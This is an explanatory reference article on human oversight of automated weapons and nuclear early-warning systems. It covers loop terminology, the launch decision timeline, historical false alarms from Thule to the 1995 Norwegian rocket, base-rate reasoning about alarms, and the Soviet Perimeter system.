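# Human oversight of automated military and nuclear systems, and the pressures that erode it

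## What does human oversight of an automated weapon or warning system mean?

Human oversight of an automated military system means that a person can check what the system reports or proposes, and can approve, change or stop what it does. The need for it is older than artificial intelligence. In the 1950s the United States built one of the first computer networks to connect the centres that controlled its fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, as Cortino and Murphy recount in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026). Automated systems now warn of missile attack, shoot down incoming rockets and propose targets for strikes. Nearly every government that uses them says that a person stays in control, which can mean anything from an officer reviewing a proposed target before any strike to a crew with seconds to stop a computer from firing a missile.

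### In, on and out of the loop

Human oversight is usually described by the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system observes something, identifies it, decides and acts. A human is in the loop when the weapon needs "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets", a phrase that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012 and that the Arms Control Association quotes in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). A human is on the loop when the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene in time.

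Israel's Iron Dome keeps a person in the loop. It detects rockets and predicts where they will land, but a person decides whether to launch an interceptor, according to The Washington Times (2024). The same article describes some US Navy ship defences as having a person on the loop. They detect, track and fire on anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft without an order, though a sailor can override them. The AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile that fighter pilots fire at other aircraft, is an example of a weapon with a person out of the loop. As *Principles into Practice* describes it, the pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the target and steers to it. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but out of it for the last stretch of flight, so the label depends on which stage it is applied to.

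The operator's role can also change within a single weapon, depending on its mode. The US Army first fielded Patriot in 1984 to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it for use against missiles. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' work on the system, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire unless an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, although the operator can still abort the missile in flight. The mode therefore determines whether the same crew, with the same radar and missiles, prevents or allows a launch by doing nothing.

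Engineers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an early-1970s defence against nuclear missiles, where a mistaken shot mattered little compared with failing to stop a warhead. The Army at first told units not to use the mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to approve each step, so crews turned it on. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few points at which they can influence an engagement once it has begun.

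Some specialists would drop the loop vocabulary. An article in War on the Rocks argues that it falsely implies continuous human oversight, and DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, wants the Pentagon to stop using it to evaluate AI and instead ask how much control people keep over the whole process. The criticism is fair, but the labels do specify what the weapon does if the person doesn't respond, though not whether the person could have made a sound decision. Advocates of "meaningful human control" try to address that with a still-contested standard that requires the person to have the information, time and authority to make a real decision about force.

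### Three different jobs

Much confusion comes from applying the same labels to people who do quite different work.

An officer who oversees a warning sensor judges whether a signal is real and tells others, but does not fire a weapon. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 manual from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The manual divides warning into detection (picking out a launch against noise such as the aurora or solar glare), discrimination (deciding whether the launch threatens anyone) and notification. According to the manual, planners can adjust the rate of false reports to suit the threat but can never reduce it to zero. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders accept more false reports to get faster warning, because troops need every second to react. For an attack on North America,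 the manual requires warning that is "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous".

When General Terrence O'Shaughnessy oversaw US defence against incoming missiles, he wanted to get away from the "human in the loop", FedScoop reported in *AI needs humans ‘on the loop’ not ‘in the loop’*. He was talking about detection, but if the commander of a Patriot battery said the same thing, he would be talking about who fires.

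The second job is supervising a defensive weapon, where the object on the screen may be seconds or minutes from impact. The supervisor can kill a friendly pilot by firing at the wrong target, or let the people the battery protects be killed by failing to stop a real attack. The supervisor may be the last person able to prevent either mistake, whereas a warning officer's mistake has to get past several other people before anyone acts on it.

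Another kind of overseer is the analyst or commander who accepts or rejects targets that decision-support software ranks or recommends. This reviewer often faces no incoming weapon, so time pressure comes largely from the pace that the organisation sets. The boundary between this job and the supervisor's can move. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV in 2026, describes a revised US targeting doctrine that foresees a shift from people who initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the shift happened, people who now approve targets would instead supervise a machine that acts unless they object.

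### A missile warning, minute by minute

Nuclear warning has the longest chain of people. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, links, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives one estimate of about 250 separate systems in the American version. Cortino and Murphy call its governing requirement "always/never", meaning that the forces must always be able to carry out a president's order and must never launch or detonate a weapon without one.

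The table follows a reconstruction in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) by Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer. Blair assumed a Russian intercontinental missile attack on the United States and a president who chooses to fire back before the missiles land.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot rocket plume and sends the data to warning centres |
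| 4 | Warning officers report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear missile threat, and brief their commanders |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and connect available advisers by telephone or video |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted targets |
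| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president states a choice and proves their identity with a code; the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and launch land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | The first incoming warheads explode |

On this schedule the president has about seven minutes to think. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who estimate less than ten minutes, including time to absorb the information. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* estimates two or three minutes at best, after officers have worked out whether the alarm is false. These estimates differ mainly in how much time each author sets aside for the steps before and after the president's choice.

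A submarine can fire from much closer than a missile field in Russia. The flight time depends on the submarine's position, but the meetings and briefings do not get shorter to match. In a hypothetical 15-minute flight, the warhead would land about five minutes after the president's first briefing, two minutes before the choice in Blair's schedule and seven minutes before the first American missile could leave its silo. Radar might confirm the attack only as the warhead landed.

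Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) dispute this picture of the process in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested. They argue that leaders move back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing options, that nuclear use is not the default, and that a president can take as long as needed or decline to act. They are right, but time is still limited for a president who wants to launch the silo-based missiles before they are destroyed. A president prepared to absorb the first strike has longer, provided that leaders and communications survive it.

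### Two sensors, and the option to fire first on a warning

Chambers and colleagues describe several checks between a sensor and a presidential decision. Analysts first interpret the data and ask whether an attack makes sense given the international situation. An attack report then counts as confirmed only if two independent sources "using different physical principles", typically infrared satellites and radar, show the attack. Specialists call this requirement "dual phenomenology". Officials then convene a conference to compare sources.

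The purpose of the rule is to combine sensors that rely on different physics. An infrared sensor can mistake sunlight for a rocket plume, as a Soviet satellite did in 1983. A second satellite of the same design might make the same mistake, but a radar would not, because it sends out its own radio pulses.

The two-sensor rule has limits even when everyone follows it. In Blair's sequence, the radars detect the missiles at 10 to 15 minutes, after the president's first briefing, so the satellites alone must justify waking the president. The rule therefore protects the final assessment more than the first call. It also applies to the sensors, but their data then pass through shared equipment. The manual that Hayes analyses includes a communications processor that combines sensor reports and sends out the result. A fault at such a point could in principle corrupt both seemingly independent reports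 at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Confirmation matters most because of launch on warning, the option to fire nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. Many American writers, Lewis among them, call it "launch under attack". The idea followed from the sensors. In 1959 the presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out that detecting a Soviet launch could give the United States time to fire its missiles before losing them, according to documents at the National Security Archive. The first warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice. By 1968 an official history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, favoured firing on warning as the answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos, according to a later National Security Archive collection (2019).

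Defenders of the option say it deters, because an attacker who hopes to destroy missiles in their silos cannot be sure of finding them there. Chambers and colleagues accept that argument and recommend keeping the option. They stress, however, that successive administrations have made it policy not to rely on it, because submarines at sea would survive an attack and could retaliate later. They consider a massive launch in response to a false alarm extremely unlikely. Critics answer that the option asks a president to make an irrevocable choice based on sensor data, before there is any physical evidence of an explosion. Lewis adds that nobody can countermand the order afterwards if the alarm proves false. The survivability of submarines makes a hasty launch less likely, but it also weakens the case for keeping an option that requires a hasty decision.

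### What a monitor needs

Putting a person at the console does little to ensure human oversight. US air-defence systems have operated for some twenty years under a requirement for "positive human control", but Hawley reports that nobody clearly defined it and that developers treated little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as enough to satisfy it. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, say the person must also be able to understand, allow, challenge or override the system's output. An override here means any decision to reject, stop or not pass on that output. Five conditions must hold for an override to be possible in practice.

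The person monitoring the system needs **independent information**. Someone who sees only the machine's conclusion can accept or reject it but cannot check it. A warning officer can compare satellite data with radar data, and both with the political situation. Patriot trainees now learn to query how the system classified an object, which helps, but the answers come from the system they are trying to check.

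Operators need enough **time** to decide as well as to act. A crew may have time to press an abort button but not to find out whether it should.

**Competence** is hard to supply because supervising a machine that usually works is a different skill from operating it. Hawley thinks people are very poor at staying vigilant for long periods and at keeping the broad picture in mind, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Competence also includes knowing how far to trust the system's output. Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) expects this bias to be strongest under the stress and ambiguity of a crisis. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting an automated output that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement.

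Authority and knowledge often belong to different people. Only the president can order an American nuclear strike, so the officers who know the sensors best cannot make the decision. In Blair's account, even the country's most senior military officer only listens to the emergency conference unless the president asks for a view. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to take part in such a discussion have had minimal exposure to the process.

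Last, the monitor needs **freedom from punishment** for using that authority in good faith. After a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F-18 in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not stopped the engagement. Hawley thought the reprimand was undeserved because the crews had done what they were trained to do. An officer who stopped an engagement against a real missile could also have expected an inquiry.

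## What did people do when nuclear warning systems gave false alarms?

People who watch nuclear warning systems have had to decide several times whether an apparent attack was real. In the five best-known false alarms, which occurred between 1960 and 1995, a radar, satellite or computer indicated an attack that was not happening, and nobody fired in response. The evidence is uneven. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to two inquiries for Congress and a series of secret memos that the government later declassified, while most of what outsiders know about the Soviet and Russian alarms comes from what participants said years later.

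### Thule, October 1960

A new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a missile attack after its pulses bounced off the moon and the system misidentified the echoes as missiles. Officers quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, which doesn't give the time in minutes. There was also reason to doubt the report because Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York for a United Nations meeting and was unlikely to have ordered an attack on the country he was visiting.

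### The training data, 9 November 1979

By 1979 most American warning data passed through the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD collected reports from satellites and radars and sent its analysis to Strategic Air Command and to the Pentagon's main and reserve command centres. On 9 November that year, its screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles by the National Security Archive's count. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that the warning appeared at all four command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch.

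The missile data came from a simulation. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but according to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the data crossed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. The staff had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but their superiors refused for lack of funds. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that NORAD got a separate test centre for $16 million after the alarm.

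Officers could tell the alarm was false because they had information from other sources. In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a file of memos by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles in flight, but the warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Some sensors sent data directly to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon as well as through NORAD, so officers there noticed the contradiction within sixty seconds.

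Officers still had to treat the warning as possibly real. American procedure had three steps: a "missile display conference" among the duty officers at the command posts, a "threat assessment conference" that added senior commanders, and a "missile attack conference" that would have brought in the president. The Pentagon convened the second. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the interval at eight minutes, counting from when the test data appeared.

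Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear unit had raised its alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the alarm and had the records, but he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

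He drew the reassuring lesson that the design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". But Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser on Soviet policy, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to Carter, and was especially worried by press reports that the top American leaders had not known of the warning at the time.

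### The faulty chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the events in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, their report to the Senate. Officers at Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, whose staff said they had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard. Then the display showed land-based missiles, and a little later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine missiles.

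The cause was a failed 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's messages to other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to check that its lines were open. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, it randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so different command posts received warnings of different numbers of missiles. NORAD's own staff could not see the error because none of their screens displayed the outgoing messages.

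The officers concluded within minutes that the data was false, because the sensors had detected no missiles. The numbers on the screens also did not follow the sequence that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing significantly different things.

It took longer to end the alarm than to recognize that it was false. The Pentagon duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, largely to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference was also a signal for other units to prepare for an attack, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post got ready to fly. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was coming, and stayed in the air for several hours.

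Three days later NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, reports that bomber crews started their engines again, but officers kept the alarm from escalating to a threat assessment conference. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests. The chip explanation is therefore strong but not quite proven.

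Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. They approved of starting the bombers' engines, because aircraft need every available minute to escape an attack and a bomber with its engines running still cannot attack without further orders. But the "air of confusion" after the officers had identified the data as false bothered them, and it raised the question of whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning and added a screen showing what was sent out. Strategic Air Command, which had previously told its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, now told him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

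Sources disagree about which of the two alarms one story belongs to. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, recounted that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning from his military assistant, William Odom. Odom told him that 250 Soviet missiles were on the way, then called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but waited for confirmation before telling the president. A minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 collection places the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits the hour better, and the faulty chip behind the June alarm, which wrote twos in place of zeros, could have produced the figure of 2,200, though not 250.

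### The Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched one land-based missile, then four more. The data came from Oko, the Soviet Union's new system of early warning satellites. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with the satellites' orbits in a rare way, and the system misidentified the glare as rocket plumes.

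Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, an engineer, was the duty officer who had to judge the satellite data. He decided that the alarm was false. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors so immediately or waited, but he did not report the warning as a real attack. Several minutes passed without confirmation, and no missile arrived.

Petrov later gave four reasons for doubting the alarm. He had learned in training that an American first strike would be massive, so an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. The report had passed through about thirty layers of automatic checks faster than he thought plausible. The ground radars had detected nothing.

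The reasons are not equally good. The number of missiles was real evidence, because he judged it using his own knowledge of how a war would probably start, which did not depend on the machine. His distrust of Oko was also real evidence, and the system turned out to have a serious flaw. The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence in the first minutes, because the radars could not see beyond the horizon and would not have detected a real attack that early either. Petrov seems to have understood how weak his case was. In a 2013 interview, he said he had never been sure that the alarm was false. He credited his civilian training, and thought that his colleagues, whose training was purely military, would have reported a launch in his place.

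Specialists disagree about how much depended on him. Blair, whose launch timeline appears above, called the false alarm the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Three weeks before it, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, who was then head of the KGB and led the Soviet Union by 1983, had told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior people in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared a Western first strike in 1983, to varying degrees. Blair thought that leaders with those fears would have retaliated if they had been told that an attack was under way and given a couple of minutes to decide.

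Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, agrees that Petrov did the right thing but doubts that the Soviet Union would have launched if he had acted differently. He counts at least three further layers of assessment and decision above Petrov's command centre. Even if everyone in those layers had believed the warning, he argues, the Soviet Union would have fired only after nuclear explosions on its territory. Russia's mission to the United Nations similarly said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would decide to use nuclear weapons based on a single source, though Russia had an obvious interest in saying so.

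Blair and Podvig are partly answering different questions. Blair's prediction assumes that leaders have already heard that an attack is under way, while the layers Podvig describes affect whether they would have heard that at all. Officers above Petrov would have had the same puzzling count of five missiles, and after some minutes their radars could have detected any warheads and would have shown none. Podvig therefore has the stronger argument about whether the warning would have reached the leaders, and the common claim that Petrov single-handedly saved the world probably goes too far. Petrov kept the leaders from having to decide whether to wait for explosions. It is harder to settle whether they would have waited, because that depends on what frightened people would have done and not on what the doctrine told them to do.

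### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

A Russian early warning radar near Murmansk detected a rocket climbing from the direction of the Norwegian Sea. It resembled a Trident, the missile that American submarines carry. A single missile could have been the start of a larger attack, since the pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion might disable Russia's radars before the main force arrived. When the rocket dropped its stages, the pieces looked like several warheads.

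This radar had correctly detected a real rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. The rocket rose to 1,453 kilometres. The scientists had notified thirty countries, including Russia, but the Russian Foreign Ministry never passed the notice to the armed forces, so the radar operators did not have it.

The alert went up the chain of command to President Boris Yeltsin, and officers brought him the "nuclear briefcase", which he could use to authorise a launch. Submarine commanders received orders to prepare for retaliation. Operators kept tracking the rocket until they could see that it was heading out to sea, away from Russia. That took about eight of the ten minutes Russian planners allowed for deciding how to respond to a submarine attack. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch.

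The episode is relevant to the argument about 1983. An ambiguous warning about a single object passed through every layer and reached the head of state within minutes, so Podvig's layers could not be relied on to stop one. Yet Yeltsin, with the briefcase open, did not fire. His decision is only limited evidence of how Soviet leaders would have responded in 1983, because Yeltsin's Russia was on far better terms with Washington than Andropov's Soviet Union was.

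### Doubt, procedure and the second sensor

| Alarm | Where the error arose | Main reason it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | The radar system misread the moon | Officers' judgement, in a thin record |
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data entered the warning computers | Other sensors showed nothing |
| NORAD, June 1980 | A chip corrupted outgoing messages | Other sensors showed nothing, and the command posts' screens disagreed |
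| Soviet Union, 1983 | Satellites misread sunlight | One officer's doubt |
| Norway, 1995 | Operators misjudged a real rocket | Continued tracking before any decision |

The 1983 alarm was the only one whose outcome depended mainly on one person's doubt. In 1979 and 1980, officers recognized the error mainly by checking the second sensor, and the conferences gave them a routine for comparing what they saw. As far as public accounts show, no independent sensor exposed the error in 1995, but the procedure left just enough time for the same radar to collect better data. Eight minutes of tracking would have been too long for a missile launched from a submarine closer to its target.

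Procedures also spread the American alarms. Crews went to their bombers under standing instructions while officers on the telephone already doubted the data, and the conference meant to end the June alarm led to another aircraft taking off. Some of this is unavoidable if forces are to be able to survive a real attack. But an adversary can see each step and may be watching for signs of an attack. When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

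Checking a second sensor worked in 1979 and 1980 partly because some sensor data did not depend on NORAD. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles fed all four command posts directly. Every other warning sensor, including the northern radars that would confirm an attack by land-based missiles, reported only through NORAD. Officers elsewhere could therefore check NORAD's computers against the satellites and coastal radars, but not against the northern radars. Without the direct lines, a fault at NORAD could have been a common-cause failure, affecting both the warning and the data used to check it.

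### The cases that nobody can study

None of the five false alarms led to a launch, but these cases alone cannot establish how reliable the safeguards are. A false alarm that ended in nuclear war might have left no memos, no Senate inquiry and few survivors to study it, so the only cases available are those that ended well. Even a safeguard that fails one time in ten would more likely than not get through five alarms without a failure.

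Less famous events give a fuller sample of how officers responded. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 missile display conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, but only four threat assessment conferences. There had never been a missile attack conference. Officers were evidently dismissing doubtful signals routinely, which supports Brown's confidence in them. These counts are uncertain, though. GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980, which the White House memo of that day contradicts. Before June 1980, NORAD also kept no record of false data from its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen guessed that such errors might occur two or three times a year.

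Petrov was not the only officer whose judgement departed from procedure and turned out to be right. In a less famous case, on 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. It had picked up an old rocket body falling from orbit. Odom noted in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have started an emergency call to bring in Brzezinski, Brown and the country's top general. The officers considered doing so but decided against it. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) relates that Odom, who was on the lower-level call, found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

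The following March, test data passed as real twice in two days, once because of a computer error and once because an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Both times officers recognised the mistake at once and no forces reacted, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). A general was watching the test teams, and on the second day the teams had briefed everyone concerned beforehand. About a week later, real missiles caused an alarm. Soviet forces had fired them from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one missile's range of possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers had determined that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

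Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these alarms, argues that they could have gone worse under other circumstances, such as a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The March launch shows that this was plausible. If it had coincided with the false alarm of November 1979, officers checking the satellites would have seen real Soviet missiles in flight. The number and direction of the missiles would not have matched the reported attack, but officers could not have used the quickest test, which was to dismiss the alarm because the sensors showed nothing.

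The record is also selective in the other direction, because neither country has ever faced a nuclear missile attack. Everyone who doubted a warning was therefore right, and nobody knows how often the same doubts would have led an officer to dismiss a real one. Petrov reasoned that five missiles were too few to start a war, but the Russian radar operators of 1995 had to take one rocket seriously because a single missile might have been enough to blind their radar.

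## Why keep a person in the decision?

Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so a computer programmed to reject all warnings would have been right as often as the people who doubted them. The record of false alarms is therefore not enough to justify a human monitor. Defenders of human monitoring need to show that a person can separate real warnings from false ones better than sensors and software alone, or that a person contributes something else, such as time or accountability. The value of a human check also depends on how often alarms are real.

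### The odds behind an alarm

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and produces one serious false alarm a year, and the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. In an average year the system produces 0.00099 real alarms and 1 false one, so the chance that a given alarm is real is 0.00099 ÷ 1.00099, or about 0.1%. An officer who confuses the share of attacks that set off an alarm (99%) with the share of alarms that come from attacks (about 0.1%) might think an alarm is almost certainly real. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy.

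Suppose a second sensor of a different kind is added, which confirms 95% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. There would then be 0.00094 confirmed real alarms a year and 0.01 confirmed false ones, so a confirmed alarm would have about a 9% chance of being real. This is a large improvement, but most confirmed alarms would still be false.

The 1% figure assumes that the two sensors fail independently. If a common-cause failure makes the second sensor confirm half of all false alarms, the chance that a confirmed alarm is real falls to about 0.2%. Two sensors in agreement would then give officers little more reason to believe an alarm than one would.

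The table repeats the calculation for a severe crisis in which the chance of an attack that year is 1 in 10.

| What officers see | Calm year (1 in 1,000) | Crisis year (1 in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 0.1% | 9% |
| An independent second sensor confirms it | 9% | 90% |
| A second sensor confirms it, but a common-cause failure affects both | 0.2% | 16% |

The same confirmed alarm is probably false in the calm year and probably real in the crisis, even though the sensors work the same way in both. An officer who has learned over many quiet years that alarms are false would be wrong to assume the same in a crisis. If the 1-in-10 chance of attack were concentrated in a single month, and false alarms still came at a rate of one a year, even an unconfirmed alarm would have about a 54% chance of being real. Nobody can measure the chance of a nuclear attack, so the number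 that affects the answer most is a matter of judgement.

Even a 90% chance that an alarm is real is not enough to decide whether to fire, because the consequences of each possible mistake matter as much as the odds. A country that fired on such alarms would start a nuclear war by mistake one time in ten, while a country with submarines at sea could wait and still retaliate.

Suppose a conventional missile-defence battery under regular fire detected 20 enemy missiles and 2 false tracks in a month. An alarm would then have about a 91% chance of being real. Firing at a false track would waste an interceptor, but failing to fire at a real missile could kill people on the ground. The case for making a person approve each shot is therefore weaker here, unless the false track might be a friendly aircraft.

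### What a person can add

**Knowledge from outside the sensors** can change these odds considerably. When the Thule radar indicated an attack in 1960, officers knew that the Soviet leader was in New York. Suppose a fact like that is ten times as likely when no attack is coming as when one is. It would cut the chance that a confirmed alarm is real from 9% to about 1% in the calm year, and from 90% to about 48% in the crisis. The officers' knowledge didn't come through the warning computers, so a fault in those computers could not have corrupted it.

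But outside knowledge can also mislead a person. In 1983, the Soviet fear of a Western first strike would have made a false alarm easier to believe. Engineers could give a computer some political information too, but only the kinds they had thought to include.

People may also catch **failures that the designers did not foresee**. The designers of the early warning system did not plan for echoes from the moon or for the faulty chip of 1980. Officers caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 mainly by checking other sensors, which software could also do. Unlike software, a person can investigate something odd that no programmed check covers, but only if they have another source to consult.

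The argument from **deliberate deception** is reasonable but has less evidence behind it, since no enemy caused any of the five well-known false alarms. An adversary who learned the exact conditions for an automatic response would know what to fake, and a third country might try to start a war between two others. Using two different sensors makes this harder, because the deceiver has to imitate both a hot rocket plume and a radar echo, but someone who broke into the computer that combines the reports might need to alter only one message. A person could at least ask who would benefit from the apparent attack.

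But people can be deceived too. An attacker who knew that American officers found a leader's visit reassuring could arrange one, and an attacker who knew Petrov's reasoning could begin with five missiles. A human monitor makes the response harder to predict, which helps against an enemy trying to provoke a launch but may also help an enemy trying to delay one.

**Delay** is useful when better evidence is on its way, as it was when Russian operators tracked the Norwegian rocket for eight minutes. But a programmer could make a computer wait just as long, and much of this argument therefore supports firing later, whether a person or a computer gives the order. A person, unlike a fixed delay, can keep waiting when something seems wrong. Waiting is risky if the missiles are in silos, and riskier if a rocket is about to hit a town.

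The argument from **moral and legal responsibility** would apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a person. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is responsible when such a system causes harm that nobody foresaw. If a person authorised the particular attack, at least that person must explain it. DiNapoli observes that placing ourselves in or on the loop gives us some comfort that humans are ultimately accountable.

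The comfort of having someone to blame can be misplaced. In the Patriot case of 2003, for example, Hawley thought the proposed reprimand was undeserved. Blaming a person who had no real chance to intervene protects the institution and does nothing for the victims. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that giving a machine authority over life and death is wrong however well it performs, which no evidence about accuracy could refute. But someone who rejects that claim can reasonably ask why more people should die to keep a less accurate human in charge.

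### The case for relying less on people

Human judgement in a nuclear emergency could be very poor. A president might have to choose a response within minutes of waking, perhaps while moving to a bunker. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by War on the Rocks, American nuclear deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular command exercises. They call the result "on-the-job training at its worst". Fatigue and fear could also push people towards firing, as Brzezinski's reaction to the 3 a.m. call suggests.

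This is a good argument for helping the president, but automatic launch is only one way to help. Computers can also speed up the work of processing sensor data, connecting advisers and presenting options, without issuing a launch order. Lowther and McGiffin propose a manual mode that does much of this, and they think presidential exercises would expose the weaknesses of the present system. Automatic launch matters most if the leaders are dead, unreachable or out of time, and the Soviet Union built a system for such cases.

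#### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet system, called Perimeter and often known in the West as the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. Its purpose was to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop it, described a sequence of conditions:

1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis.
2. The system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
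3. If it detects explosions, it checks whether communications with the General Staff still work. If they do, and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, it shuts down.
4. If the communications are dead, it gives launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.

Those officers could then launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio firing orders to the surviving missiles.

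Accounts disagree about whether a person makes the final launch decision in Perimeter. A former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces said in 1992 that the system would launch everything automatically. A senior General Staff officer said the same year that the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. In later accounts, including Podvig's, people generally make the final decision, though with very little information.

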